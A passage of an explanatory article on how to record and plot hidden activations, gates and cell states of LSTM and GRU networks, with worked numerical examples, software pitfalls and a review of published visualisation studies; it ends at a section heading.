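# Plotting the hidden activations of LSTM and GRU networks across a sentence: how it is done and what it shows

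## How LSTM and GRU networks update their memory at each word

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries forward a list of numbers as its memory of what came before. Most work on text with these networks uses one of two designs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues introduced a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). Both contain gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every element. The gates control how much of the old memory the network keeps and how much new material it adds.

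To plot the hidden activations of an LSTM or GRU network, people choose one number in its memory, record its value at every word of a text, and draw the values as a curve or a strip of colours. They do this because training produces many weights but no description of what any of them is for. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks with one to three layers and roughly 50,000 to 1.3 million weights, which is small by later standards. A curve that jumps at "not" and falls back at the end of the clause is at least a clue to how the network handles negation. How good a clue it is depends on which number the curve shows, since an LSTM computes six for every unit at every word, and they can change in quite different ways.

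Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2020. Language processing has since moved to transformers, which relate the words of a text to one another directly and carry no running memory from word to word. In *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, Hirschi (2026) attributes the move partly to speed, because recurrent networks must process text in order and so gain less from parallel hardware, and partly to their gradual forgetting of distant inputs. Forgetting can be an advantage outside language, as when Hirschi uses an LSTM to predict the moisture of wildfire fuels, which depends more on recent weather than on old weather.

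### From a sentence to a prediction

Text enters the network as a sequence of tokens, which are words, characters or bytes depending on the network. The network first converts the token at position $t$ into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), written $x_t$ in the equations below. In a character-level network, $x_t$ can be all zeros except for a single 1 in the entry assigned to that character. Karpathy and colleagues needed 87 entries for *War and Peace*. Word-level networks usually learn a denser vector for each word, which had 100 entries in the translation system of Cho and colleagues.

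The network then combines $x_t$ with the hidden state from the previous token, $h_{t-1}$, to produce a new hidden state, $h_t$. It applies the same weights at every position. For "the film was not good" the update runs five times, and the state after the fourth holds whatever the network has kept of "the film was not". Each coordinate of the hidden state is a unit, and its value at a given token is its activation. Because a unit has exactly one activation per token, its activations can be plotted along the sentence. The number of units varies widely between networks. Cho and colleagues used 1,000, while Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, used only 15, because their networks only had to work out sums such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". Many networks also stack several recurrent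 layers, with the hidden state of one layer serving as the input to the layer above.

Something has to turn hidden states into an answer, and two arrangements recur in the plotting literature. A classifier gives one answer for the whole text. If the question is whether a review is positive, the usual output is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_T + b)$$

where $h_T$ is the hidden state after the last token, $w$ holds one weight per unit, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A next-token language model gives an answer after every token, namely a probability for each token that could come next:

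$$P(x_{t+1} = k \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h_t)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $w_k$ contains the output weights for token $k$. The training text needs no labels, because the next token in the text is the correct answer for each prediction.

The difference affects what a plot is likely to show. In a language model, the hidden state at "not" must already favour the words that tend to follow "not". In a classifier that answers only at the end, training does not directly constrain a unit's activations midway, as long as the final state is right. In both cases, a unit affects the output through its activation multiplied by a weight $w$, so the sign of a curve can't be interpreted without checking $w$. In a sentiment classifier, for example, a positive activation pushes a review towards "negative" if $w$ is below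 zero.

### The LSTM: a store, a display and three gates

The simplest recurrent network has no gates. It computes $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights and $\tanh$ squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The network applies the same matrix $U$ and the same $\tanh$ to its hidden state at every token, so old information fades quickly. *Gated Recurrent Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of "the keys to the cabinet in the hall". The next verb must be "are" because "keys", some 30 characters back, is plural. With a single unit and a recurrent weight of 0.9, at most about 4% of a signal survives 30 steps. The correction signal that training sends backwards through the text shrinks in the same way, so the network also has trouble learning that the verb depends on "keys".

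The LSTM gets round this with a second memory vector, the cell state $c_t$, which it changes only by scaling and adding. In the standard form, which Karpathy and colleagues use and which the documentation of the programming library PyTorch also gives, the update is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
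g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= c_{t-1} \odot f_t + g_t \odot i_t \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols are these:

- $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, and $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ are the hidden state and cell state that the previous token left behind. Both normally start at zero.
- $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates, each with one value per unit.
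- $g_t$ is the candidate, the new content on offer at this token, between −1 and 1. PyTorch calls it the "cell gate", though it is not a gate in the sense used here, since it can go negative.
- Each $W$ is a matrix of weights on the token, each $U$ a matrix of weights on the previous hidden state, and each $b$ a vector of constants. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards.
- $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit, so that unit 7's forget gate touches only unit 7's cell value.

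Because a gate multiplies something, its meaning is easiest to see at the two ends of its range.

| Gate | Near 0 | Near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input ($i$) | The candidate stays out of the cell | The candidate goes in at full strength |
| Forget ($f$) | The old cell value disappears | The old cell value carries over unchanged |
| Output ($o$) | The cell value stays out of the hidden state, so $h$ is near 0 | The hidden state shows the cell value, squeezed by $\tanh$ |

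The forget gate's name is misleading, since a high value means that the cell forgets less. Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000, and the 1997 LSTM design had no way to clear its memory.

A forget gate that looks open can still lose information fast. If the gate stays at a constant value $f$, a stored value shrinks by the factor $f^k$ over $k$ tokens. Dive into Deep Learning gives the half-life as about 7 tokens at $f = 0.9$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Karpathy and colleagues count any gate above 0.9 as saturated, and 0.9 and 0.99 are hard to tell apart on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. But after twenty tokens, which is three or four words in a character-level network, 12% of the value remains at 0.9 and 82% at 0.99.

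A forget gate's behavior may also come partly from how the programmer set it up. If the gates' constants start at zero, every gate starts training at about 0.5, and memory halves at each token. To help the network learn long dependencies, programmers sometimes start the forget gate's constant at a high value such as +5, which puts the gate at 0.993 before training. A forget gate that stays near 1 throughout a text is weaker evidence of learning if it started there.

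Other units, the layer above and the output layer receive only the hidden state $h$. The cell state $c$ is used only within its own unit, and in the standard equations it is not an input even to that unit's gates. A unit can therefore store a value in $c$ for many tokens without affecting anything else until its output gate opens.

### One memory cell on "not good ,"

The following cell shows how that affects a plot. It runs one LSTM unit, starting from $c = 0$, on the three tokens "not", "good" and a comma. The gate and candidate values are invented to make the mechanism clear; a trained network would compute them from its weights.

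| Token | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ (candidate) | $o$ | $c$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.931 | 0.073 |
| good | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| , | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.046 |

Before the network reads "not", the cell state is 0, so the forget gate has no effect. The input gate is almost fully open and the candidate is large, which gives $c = 0.90 \times 0 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.931$. The output gate is nearly shut, so the hidden state is only $h = 0.10 \times \tanh(0.931) = 0.073$.

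At "good", the input gate nearly closes, so the word adds only 0.01 to the cell, and the forget gate keeps 97% of the previous value: $c = 0.97 \times 0.931 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.913$. The output gate now opens, giving $h = 0.90 \times \tanh(0.913) = 0.650$.

At the comma, the forget gate falls to 0.10, so the cell state drops to $0.10 \times 0.913 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.091$ and the hidden state to $0.50 \times \tanh(0.091) = 0.046$.

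The unit stores something in $c$ at "not" and outputs it in $h$ at "good". The value of $c$ rises at "not", stays high through "good" and collapses at the comma, because the input gate is open only at "not" and the forget gate is shut only at the comma. Someone who plots only $h$ sees 0.073, 0.650 and 0.046, with a single spike at "good", and could easily mistake the unit for one that responds to "good", perhaps a detector of praise.

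The mistake is clear if we remove "not" and start the text at "good". With the same gate values, $c = 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.010$ and $h = 0.009$, so the spike disappears. In a real network the gates would also change a little, because they depend on the previous hidden state. Dive into Deep Learning has a one-step example of the same gap between the cell state and the hidden state, with values of 0.71 and 0.12.

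The comma wipes out this unit's stored value, so a classifier that takes only the last hidden state would receive 0.046 from it. The stored value can still affect the result because, at the comma, the layer computes every gate and candidate using the hidden state at "good", which includes this unit's 0.650. Other units can pick up the signal at that step and carry it further, but a plot of one unit cannot show whether they do. Researchers have trained a two-unit LSTM that handles "not good", so negation does not need a large network, but a trained network may handle it differently from this cell.

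### The GRU: one memory, always on display

The GRU does away with the separate cell state and has two gates. In the original convention the equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b) \\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

where $r_t$ is the reset gate, $z_t$ the update gate and $\tilde{h}_t$ the candidate; the other symbols mean what they did for the LSTM. (Cho and colleagues leave out the constants $b$.)

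The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When all the reset gates are near 1, the candidate takes the whole old state into account, and when all are near 0, it depends only on the current token. The update gate $z$ then mixes the old state with the candidate. In this convention, a value near 0 replaces the old state with the candidate, and a value near 1 keeps the old state whatever the reset gate does. A dip in the reset gate alone therefore doesn't show that a unit has cleared its memory. Cho and colleagues write that a reset gate near 0 forces the hidden state to ignore its past, but by their own equation this also depends on the update gate.

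The GRU's update gate replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates. It sets what share of the old value a unit keeps, and the rest of the new value comes from the candidate. An LSTM cell can keep all of its old value and still add to it, so its value can rise above 1. A GRU unit's new value always lies between its old value and its candidate, so it stays between −1 and 1.

A GRU also has no output gate, which changes the plots. In the "not good ," example, with invented update gates of 0.05, 0.97 and 0.10 and the same candidates as before, the hidden state is 0.931, 0.909 and 0.091. The plateau that would be hidden in an LSTM's $c$ now appears in $h$, so in this respect a GRU's hidden state is more like an LSTM's cell state than its hidden state.

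The GRU is simpler than the LSTM but seems about as accurate. Karpathy and colleagues trained both on *War and Peace*, along with ungated networks of nearly equal size, and scored them by cross-entropy, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the character that actually comes next. In one comparison of three-layer networks, the GRU scored 1.138, the LSTM 1.141 and the ungated network 1.239.

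### Two opposite conventions for the update gate

Karpathy and colleagues swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ in the last GRU equation, writing $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, so an update gate near 1 overwrites the state. Hupkes and colleagues follow the original equation and describe the gate as the proportion of the old activation that the unit retains, so a value near 1 keeps it.

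Current software also differs, though most of the documentation checked here follows the original form. The network keeps the old state when the gate is near 1 in both PyTorch's *GRU* page and the *GRU* definition in ONNX, a standard format for moving networks between programs. The library BrainPy uses the opposite form and cites a 2014 comparison of gated networks by Chung and colleagues, which shares authors with the original GRU paper from the same year. In a post on PyTorch's forum, *Possible typo in the documentation for GRU*, a user pointed to the Chung paper and asked whether PyTorch had its equation backwards, but the equation was correct.

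| Source | Old state's share | Update gate near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | $z$ | keeps |
| Hupkes and colleagues | $z$ | keeps |
| Dive into Deep Learning | $z$ | keeps |
| PyTorch | $z$ | keeps |
| ONNX | $z$ | keeps |
| Karpathy and colleagues | $1 - z$ | overwrites |
| BrainPy | $1 - z$ | overwrites |

The two versions are equally powerful. Since $\sigma(-a) = 1 - \sigma(a)$, flipping the sign of every weight and constant in the update gate converts one version into the other without changing the hidden states. Only the plot of the gate changes. The update gate of the GRU unit above has the values 0.05, 0.97, 0.10 in the original convention and 0.95, 0.03, 0.90 in the other, so a peak at "good" becomes a trough. Confusing the conventions can also reverse a written conclusion. Karpathy and colleagues report that the update gates in their GRU's first layer rarely come near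 0, and take this as a sign that the layer hardly uses its previous state. A reader who assumed the original convention would conclude that the layer's state hardly changes.

When the documentation is missing, the recorded values show whether a high gate value keeps the previous hidden state. It does if $h_t$ nearly equals $h_{t-1}$ at every token where the gate is very close to 1.

Implementations also differ in when they apply the reset gate. Cho and colleagues multiply the old state by the reset gate before applying the matrix $U$. PyTorch applies the matrix first, for efficiency according to its documentation. TensorFlow and ONNX offer both orders, but TensorFlow defaults to PyTorch's and ONNX to the original. The order changes what the curve of a single reset gate describes. In the original order, a reset gate near 0 on unit 7 removes unit 7's old value from the candidates of all units.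 In PyTorch's order, it removes the old values of all units from the candidate of unit 7. Karpathy and colleagues and Hupkes and colleagues both use the original order. A finding about one reset gate in a paper that uses this order does not carry over directly to a network built from PyTorch's standard layer.

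## Recording the values and drawing the plot

Most software discards nearly all the gate and cell values it computes while processing a sentence, so plotting a forget gate usually requires recomputing it from the trained weights with the equations above. Mistakes are easy to miss because a gate computed from the wrong weights still lies between 0 and 1 and looks normal on a plot.

### Recording every value

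The steps are the same for an LSTM and a GRU:

1. Load the trained weights and keep them fixed. Turn off dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero. If it stays on, the same sentence gives a different curve on every run.
2. Split the text into tokens exactly as in training, and keep the list to label the plot.
3. Set the starting state, normally to zeros.
4. Process the tokens in order. At each one, save $i$, $f$, $o$, $g$, $c$ and $h$ for every unit of every layer, or $r$, $z$, $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ for a GRU.
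5. Run the same text through the software's own layer and compare its output with the saved values.
6. Draw the plot.

For one sentence this produces very little data. Twenty tokens and a single LSTM layer of 60 units give 7,200 numbers. But the one-layer, 512-unit LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* would produce about 920 million numbers over its test set of 300,000 characters. To compute statistics at that scale, it makes more sense to update running counts at each token than to save everything.

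The comparison in step 5 has to cover the whole sentence. In the "not good ," example, the forget gate at "not" multiplied a cell value of zero, so even a badly wrong gate would have given the right cell state there, and the error would first appear at "good". The values may not match to the last digit, because computers round, and the page for PyTorch's *LSTM* also warns that some versions of the Nvidia code PyTorch uses on graphics cards give results that vary between runs. A difference in the sixth decimal place is harmless, but one in the second means the recomputation is wrong.

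### What the software returns

PyTorch's LSTM returns the last layer's hidden state at every token, along with the final hidden and cell states of every layer. Keras' LSTM returns only the last hidden state unless the programmer asks for the full sequence, and it too gives the cell state only at the end. Neither returns the gate or candidate values.

To get the cell state at every token from a network that reads left to right, one can feed the layer one token at a time, passing the hidden and cell states it returns back in as the starting state for the next token. Each "final" state is then the state after the token just read. In PyTorch this also gives the hidden states of the lower layers.

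The gate values have to be computed from the weights. PyTorch stacks the weights for the three gates and the candidate in one matrix, in the order input, forget, candidate, output. A layer with 20 units and 10 inputs has a matrix of 80 rows and 10 columns, and unit 7 (counting from 0) uses rows 7, 27, 47 and 67. Someone who expects the output gate to come third would use row 47, which belongs to the candidate, and get plausible but wrong gate values after applying the sigmoid. PyTorch also stores two constants for each gate where the equations above have one, and in an LSTM the two can be added together.

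In PyTorch's GRU this shortcut works for the gates but not for the candidate, because the reset gate multiplies one of the two constants along with the old state. Adding the constants first therefore gives a wrong answer whenever the reset gate is below 1. Keras' *GRU layer* can apply the reset gate before or after the matrix multiplication, and its documentation is inconsistent about the default, which is given as "before" in one passage and "after" in the list of arguments. Recomputing the hidden states both ways and comparing them with the layer's own output shows which order a particular network uses.

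Some networks also depart from the standard equations:

- In Keras, a programmer can replace the sigmoid in the gates with another function or with none, in which case a "gate" can go outside the range from 0 to 1.
- PyTorch has an option that multiplies the LSTM's hidden state by a further matrix and changes its size. Unit 7 of $h$ then no longer corresponds to unit 7 of $c$.
- Some LSTMs let each gate read the cell state directly, which adds a term to every gate equation.

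Another error is to mix up the dimensions of the recorded array. By default, PyTorch orders hidden states by token, text and unit, while Keras puts the text first. Swapping the token and text dimensions gives a curve that runs across different texts at one position, and it may look as plausible as the correct one. If the software processed several texts together, it may also have padded the short ones with filler tokens, whose activations don't belong in the plot.

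### Layer, reading direction and starting state

In a stacked network, unit 7 of the first layer does not correspond to unit 7 of the second. A plot made from PyTorch's `output` tensor covers only the last layer, and lower layers can behave quite differently, as the gate statistics below show.

Many classifiers use a bidirectional network, in which one set of units processes the text forwards and another processes it backwards. PyTorch joins their activations into one vector, so in a layer with 20 units per direction, coordinates 0 to 19 are forward units and 20 to 39 are backward units. On "the film was not good", a backward unit starts at "good". If it activates at "not", it may be responding to "good" or to the combination, because it has already processed both words. Its activation at "good" can't depend on "not". From the second layer upwards, units in either direction can respond to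 words on both sides, because each layer takes in both directions of the layer below.

Backward units also complicate the recording because they must start from the end of the text, so feeding one token at a time no longer works. The solution is to run the backward weights over the reversed text, one layer at a time, and then flip the results. Keras returns the activations in reversed order when it runs a layer backwards, so without the flip the value for "good" is assigned to "the". In PyTorch, the backward half of the output at the last token reflects only that token, so the final row doesn't summarize the sentence in both directions.

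The starting state matters most for the opening words, though its influence can last for many tokens in a cell whose forget gate stays near 1. Both libraries start from zeros by default, but Keras has a setting that carries the last state of one batch into the next. A network trained that way rarely had a zero state in the middle of a passage, so starting a recording there from zeros can give misleading values. A unit that tracks whether a quotation is open will also give misleading values if the recording starts halfway through the quotation. For a minimal pair, both texts should start from the same state.

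### Four kinds of plot

*Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) surveyed the charts used to explain language models and found that most are familiar types. For recurrent networks, these include heat maps, line charts of cells and gates, and saturation plots.

Coloured text, with each token shaded by one unit's value, is the easiest plot to make. Karpathy and colleagues shade each character by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. The hidden state would have this value if the output gate were fully open, so the shading shows stored information that $h$ may not. For the LSTM cell in the "not good ," example, $\tanh(c)$ is 0.73, 0.72 and 0.09, which makes "not" and "good" almost equally blue and leaves the comma nearly colourless. Shading by $h$ (0.07, 0.65 and 0.05) would noticeably colour only "good".

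Coloured text is good for finding where in a long passage a unit switches, because hundreds of characters fit on a page. But few people can tell 0.6 from 0.7 by shade, and each copy of the text shows only one unit. The $\tanh$ also flattens large values, so cells at 3 and 10 both look fully blue. Yet with a forget gate steady at 0.9, a value of 3 takes about 11 tokens to fall to 1, and a value of 10 takes about 22.

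A heat map shows many units at once in a grid with one row per unit and one column per token, or the other way round. The colour of each square gives the activation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drew such grids for networks with 60 units. They also placed the final states of several phrases side by side, which makes it easy to compare a phrase with its negation. Outside language, Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues (2027), in *Non-linear Mechanical Field Reconstruction Coupling Recurrent Neural Networks with Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks*, used heat maps to show the 64 units of an LSTM that tracks the stress in a deforming plate.

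In the heat map of their 15-unit arithmetic GRU, Hupkes and colleagues printed next to each token whether the network should be adding or subtracting at that point, so a reader can look for units that change when the operation changes. Below the grid they drew the output weights on the same colour scale. Units 1 and 12 both changed sharply whenever the operation went from plus to minus, but their output weights show a difference that the activations alone don't. Unit 1 pushes the answer down, while unit 12 has a weight close to zero, so it hardly affects the answer directly. Unit 12 could still matter through its effect on other units at later tokens.

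The order of the rows in a heat map is arbitrary. Swapping units 3 and 40, along with all their weights, gives the same network, so a block of colour across neighbouring rows means no more than the same colours in scattered rows. There is also no reason to expect unit 7 to have the same function after the network is retrained from a different random start. Sorting the rows, for example by output weight or by activation at "not", can help. However, sorting by activation at "not" produces a neat gradient in that column even from random numbers, so the pattern needs checking on sentences not used for the sorting.

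A line plot puts the tokens along the horizontal axis and the activation on the vertical axis. It is the best choice for reading the size of activations and for comparing the quantities within one unit, with $f$, $i$, $c$, $o$ and $h$ in separate panels above the same tokens. It becomes unreadable with dozens of units. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and Pfister, 2016) is an interactive tool that draws hidden units as lines over the text. To reduce the crowding, the user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool selects units by their activation there. It then searches the data for other passages with a similar pattern.

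A difference plot subtracts the activations for one text from those for another, token by token, and is the natural choice for a minimal pair. Here is the cell state of the LSTM unit from the last section, with the gate values held the same in both texts:

| | not | good | , |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ for "not good ," | 0.931 | 0.913 | 0.091 |
| $c$ for "good ," | – | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Difference | – | 0.903 | 0.090 |

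Adding "not" moves every later word along one position, so the subtraction has to pair "good" with "good". The difference of 0.903 at "good" is due to adding "not", the only change to the text, but some or all of it might come from adding any word. A second plot of "very good" against "good" would show how much.

Li and colleagues drew two sentences containing "though" as heat maps and added a last row with the absolute difference at each token. Absolute differences are easy to scan but lose the direction of the change. A unit that falls from 0.3 to −0.3 and one that rises from 0.3 to 0.9 both have an absolute difference of 0.6. A signed difference is more informative for sentiment, where the sign often matters most.

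The same method can show how long a disturbance lasts. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, inserted a burst of noise into a recording and plotted how much it changed the cell values of an LSTM and a GRU. In some LSTM cells, even in the top layer, the change lasted almost to the end of the recording. In the GRU it was gone after a few frames (short slices of audio). They conclude that the GRU copes better with noise but remembers less. The paper gives no average over many recordings, so this is better evidence that the two networks can differ in this way than of how much they usually differ.

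### Choosing the colour scale

A heat map needs a rule that turns numbers into colours, and the rule can create a pattern that isn't in the network. Take two invented units on "the film was not good":

| Unit | the | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.501 |
| B | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Unit A barely moves, while unit B switches from strongly negative to strongly positive at "not". Suppose the program rescales each unit separately, so that its lowest value in the sentence becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

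$$x' = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

| Unit | the | film | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rescaled | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B, rescaled | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Unit A now covers the full range of colours and peaks at "not", so it looks like a negation detector, and if anything a more specific one than unit B, because it falls back at "good". On a fixed scale from −1 to 1, unit A would be a stripe of one colour. Its range is 0.004, compared with 1.70 for unit B, so its output weight would have to be 425 times larger for its changes to have as large a direct effect on the prediction. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation also makes small changes like unit A's look large.

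Rescaling also shifts the middle colour away from zero, to 0.502 in unit A and 0.05 in unit B, so the colour no longer shows the sign of an activation. Rescaling each unit is useful for comparing when units change if some have much smaller ranges than others. In that case, the original range belongs beside each row.

A fixed colour scale is safer for most purposes. Plotting programs often stretch the colours to the smallest and largest values in each picture, so the same blue can mean 0.3 in one heat map and 0.9 in the next unless the programmer sets the limits by hand. Gates fit a scale from 0 to 1 with a single colour that deepens as the value rises. The hidden state and the candidate fit a scale from −1 to 1 with two colours that meet at a neutral shade at zero.

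An LSTM's cell state is harder to fit on a plot because it has no upper or lower limit. Tang and colleagues studied LSTM and GRU speech networks with 512 units per layer. They picked 50 units at random from each layer, recorded their memory values over 500 utterances, and plotted each unit's distribution. For the GRU, these values are the hidden state, which they call the cell. Most LSTM values lay near zero, though they were less concentrated there in the higher layer plotted. Some were so large that the researchers clipped values to the range −10 to 10 to keep the plot readable. The GRU values, which cannot go beyond −1 and +1, clustered near those limits, more clearly in the higher layer.

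The two networks therefore need different colour scales. On a scale from −10 to 10, the GRU's range covers only the middle tenth of the colours, so a unit that flips from −1 to +1 would look almost constant. On a scale from −1 to 1, LSTM cell values of 1.5 and 9 look the same. Tang and colleagues studied audio, and the gates in their LSTM took the cell state as an input, so the values in a text network may have a different spread. A quick histogram of the recorded values shows which scale is needed.

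Tang and colleagues suggest, based on these distributions, that an LSTM represents information with large values in a few units, while a GRU relies on contrasts among many units. They offer this partly as a conjecture, and the distributions alone don't establish it because they don't show which values affect the output.

They also plotted the whole memory at once, drawing the cell values at each frame as one point in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other. The path through these points was much smoother for the LSTM than for the GRU, which fits with the longer effect of noise. Distances in a t-SNE picture are unreliable, so the noise experiment is stronger evidence. Based on what they saw, they changed the top LSTM layer to update its cells at the end of each step, as the GRU does. Its path became less smooth, and the word error rate of the four-layer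 network fell from 9.67% to 9.10%.

### Saturation plots

The plots so far show activations token by token. A saturation plot drops the tokens and summarises how each gate behaves over a long text. Karpathy and colleagues made theirs as follows:

1. Run the network over the test text and record every gate at every token.
2. For each gate, work out the fraction of tokens at which it is above 0.9 (right-saturated) and the fraction at which it is below 0.1 (left-saturated).
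3. Draw the gate as one circle, with the right-saturated fraction on the horizontal axis and the left-saturated fraction on the vertical axis.

Suppose a forget gate has the values 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.92, 0.05, 0.96, 0.50, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.03 over ten tokens. Seven are above 0.9 and two are below 0.1, so its circle goes at (0.7, 0.2). The two fractions can't add up to more than 1, so every circle lies on or below the diagonal line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Gates close to the diagonal are nearly always open or shut, while gates near the origin are partly open for most tokens.

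Karpathy and colleagues found several of their LSTMs' forget gates in the bottom right corner of the plot, which means these gates were open almost all the time. They describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, which add up new content and lose almost nothing. The plot isn't quite enough to show that the cells are "nearly perfect", because a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.91 loses its contents far sooner than one whose gate stays at 0.999, yet both gates appear at the same point.

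No forget gate was consistently shut, so no cell always discarded its previous value. No output gate was consistently open or shut either, so a plot of $h$ would show at least part of every unit's cell value some of the time.

Karpathy and colleagues found that gates in the higher layers were mostly open or shut, while those in the first layer gathered near the origin of the plot. They did not expect the first-layer result, which appeared in all their models, and write that they struggle to explain it. A reader may therefore find little clean switching in first-layer gates, even in a network whose upper layers switch sharply.

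The first layer of their GRU was similar. Its reset gates were almost never above 0.9, and its update gates rarely came near 0, where they would keep the old state in their convention. They conclude that the layer hardly uses its previous state, but these numbers don't establish that. An update gate that stays at 0.5 never comes near 0, yet it keeps half of the old value at every character. Only 3% remains after five characters, so the layer would still have a short memory.

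Hupkes and colleagues drew the same plot for their arithmetic GRU. Because it had only 15 units, they could show expressions of several lengths in one plot, with a circle for each gate at each length. Most update gates lay on one of the two axes, so a gate that was sometimes wide open was rarely shut, and vice versa. Some units kept their old value for a substantial share of the time, and a few were right-saturated more often for some expressions than for others. Hupkes and colleagues use the original GRU convention, so update gates on the right of their plot belong to units that keep their old value, while those on the right of Karpathy and colleagues' plot belong to units that overwrite it.

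Several reset gates were often near 0, and Hupkes and colleagues interpreted this as units working in "feedforward mode", responding only to the current token. But in their form of the GRU, a unit ignores the past only if its update gate and all the layer's reset gates are near 0. The saturation plot shows each gate separately, so it can't show whether two gates were near 0 at the same token. Counting the tokens at which a unit's update gate and all the layer's reset gates are below 0.1 would show this, using only the values already saved in step 4 of the recording.

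## Choosing which units to plot

These plots can legibly show a few dozen units at most, but a layer may have thousands. The LSTM with the "sentiment neuron", which a later section covers, has 4,096. Researchers have to choose which units to plot, by eye or with a program, and their choice affects how far a reader can trust the plot. The more units they search, the more likely the best-looking one matches only by chance the pattern they are looking for.

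### Reading the units one by one

The most direct method is to colour a text by each unit in turn and read the results. Karpathy and colleagues found their interpretable cells this way. They wanted to know whether ordinary training on real text produces such cells. A person could set weights by hand to make a cell record whether the text is inside a quotation, but training might not produce those weights.

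They used two very different texts. *War and Peace* is about 3.3 million characters of nearly plain prose. The Linux kernel file is about 6.2 million characters of program code, with strict rules for brackets and quotation marks. In the best LSTMs for these texts, they found cells with the following patterns:

- One cell starts each line at a high value and falls a little with every character until the line ends, so its value reflects the length of the line so far.
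- Another is on inside quotation marks and off outside them.
- In the code, one cell is on inside the brackets that follow an "if", and others are on inside strings or comments.
- A further cell rises with the indentation of the code, so deeper blocks give higher values.

The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100 and so could not directly link quotation marks further apart than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on short passages and then work on longer ones too. This is plausible given the LSTM equations, because the length of the quotation matters little if the forget gate stays near 1 on ordinary characters and drops towards 0 at the closing quotation mark. But for half of a stored value to remain after 230 characters, the gate must stay at about 0.997, unless the cell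 keeps adding to the value through its input gate.

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" compared an LSTM with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM did better on special characters that depend on distant context. This is consistent with the LSTM keeping track of quotations and brackets, but it doesn't show that the particular cells that appear to track them are responsible for the improvement.

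Most cells show no interpretable pattern. In his May 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy wrote that about 5% of cells were interpretable. He gives no rule for deciding which cells count, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

The post also shows four units from an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with the text coloured by each unit's hidden state. One is active inside web addresses. Another is active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second bracket. A third changes steadily from the start of the link to its end, and the last drops sharply after the first "w" of "www". Karpathy chose these four because they looked interesting. He calls his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the information in the hidden state is largely distributed.

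Inspecting coloured text by eye works best for units that track visible patterns. A unit that tracks quotations stands out, but a reader could easily miss one that tracks whether the subject of the sentence is plural.

A quicker version is to list the tokens at which a unit is most active. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) describes studies that used this method and found some units that respond to a category of meaning and others to a grammatical class. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) gives such lists for an LSTM that translates English into French. The top ten words for unit 1925 are the names of nine months and "presidential". For unit 1960 they are "no", "No", "not", "nothing", "nor", "neither", "or", "none", "whether" and "appeal", so it looks like a negation unit.

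These lists leave out the context, so the invented cell in the "not good ," example would have "good" at the top of its list, with no sign of negation.

### Ranking by fit to an annotation

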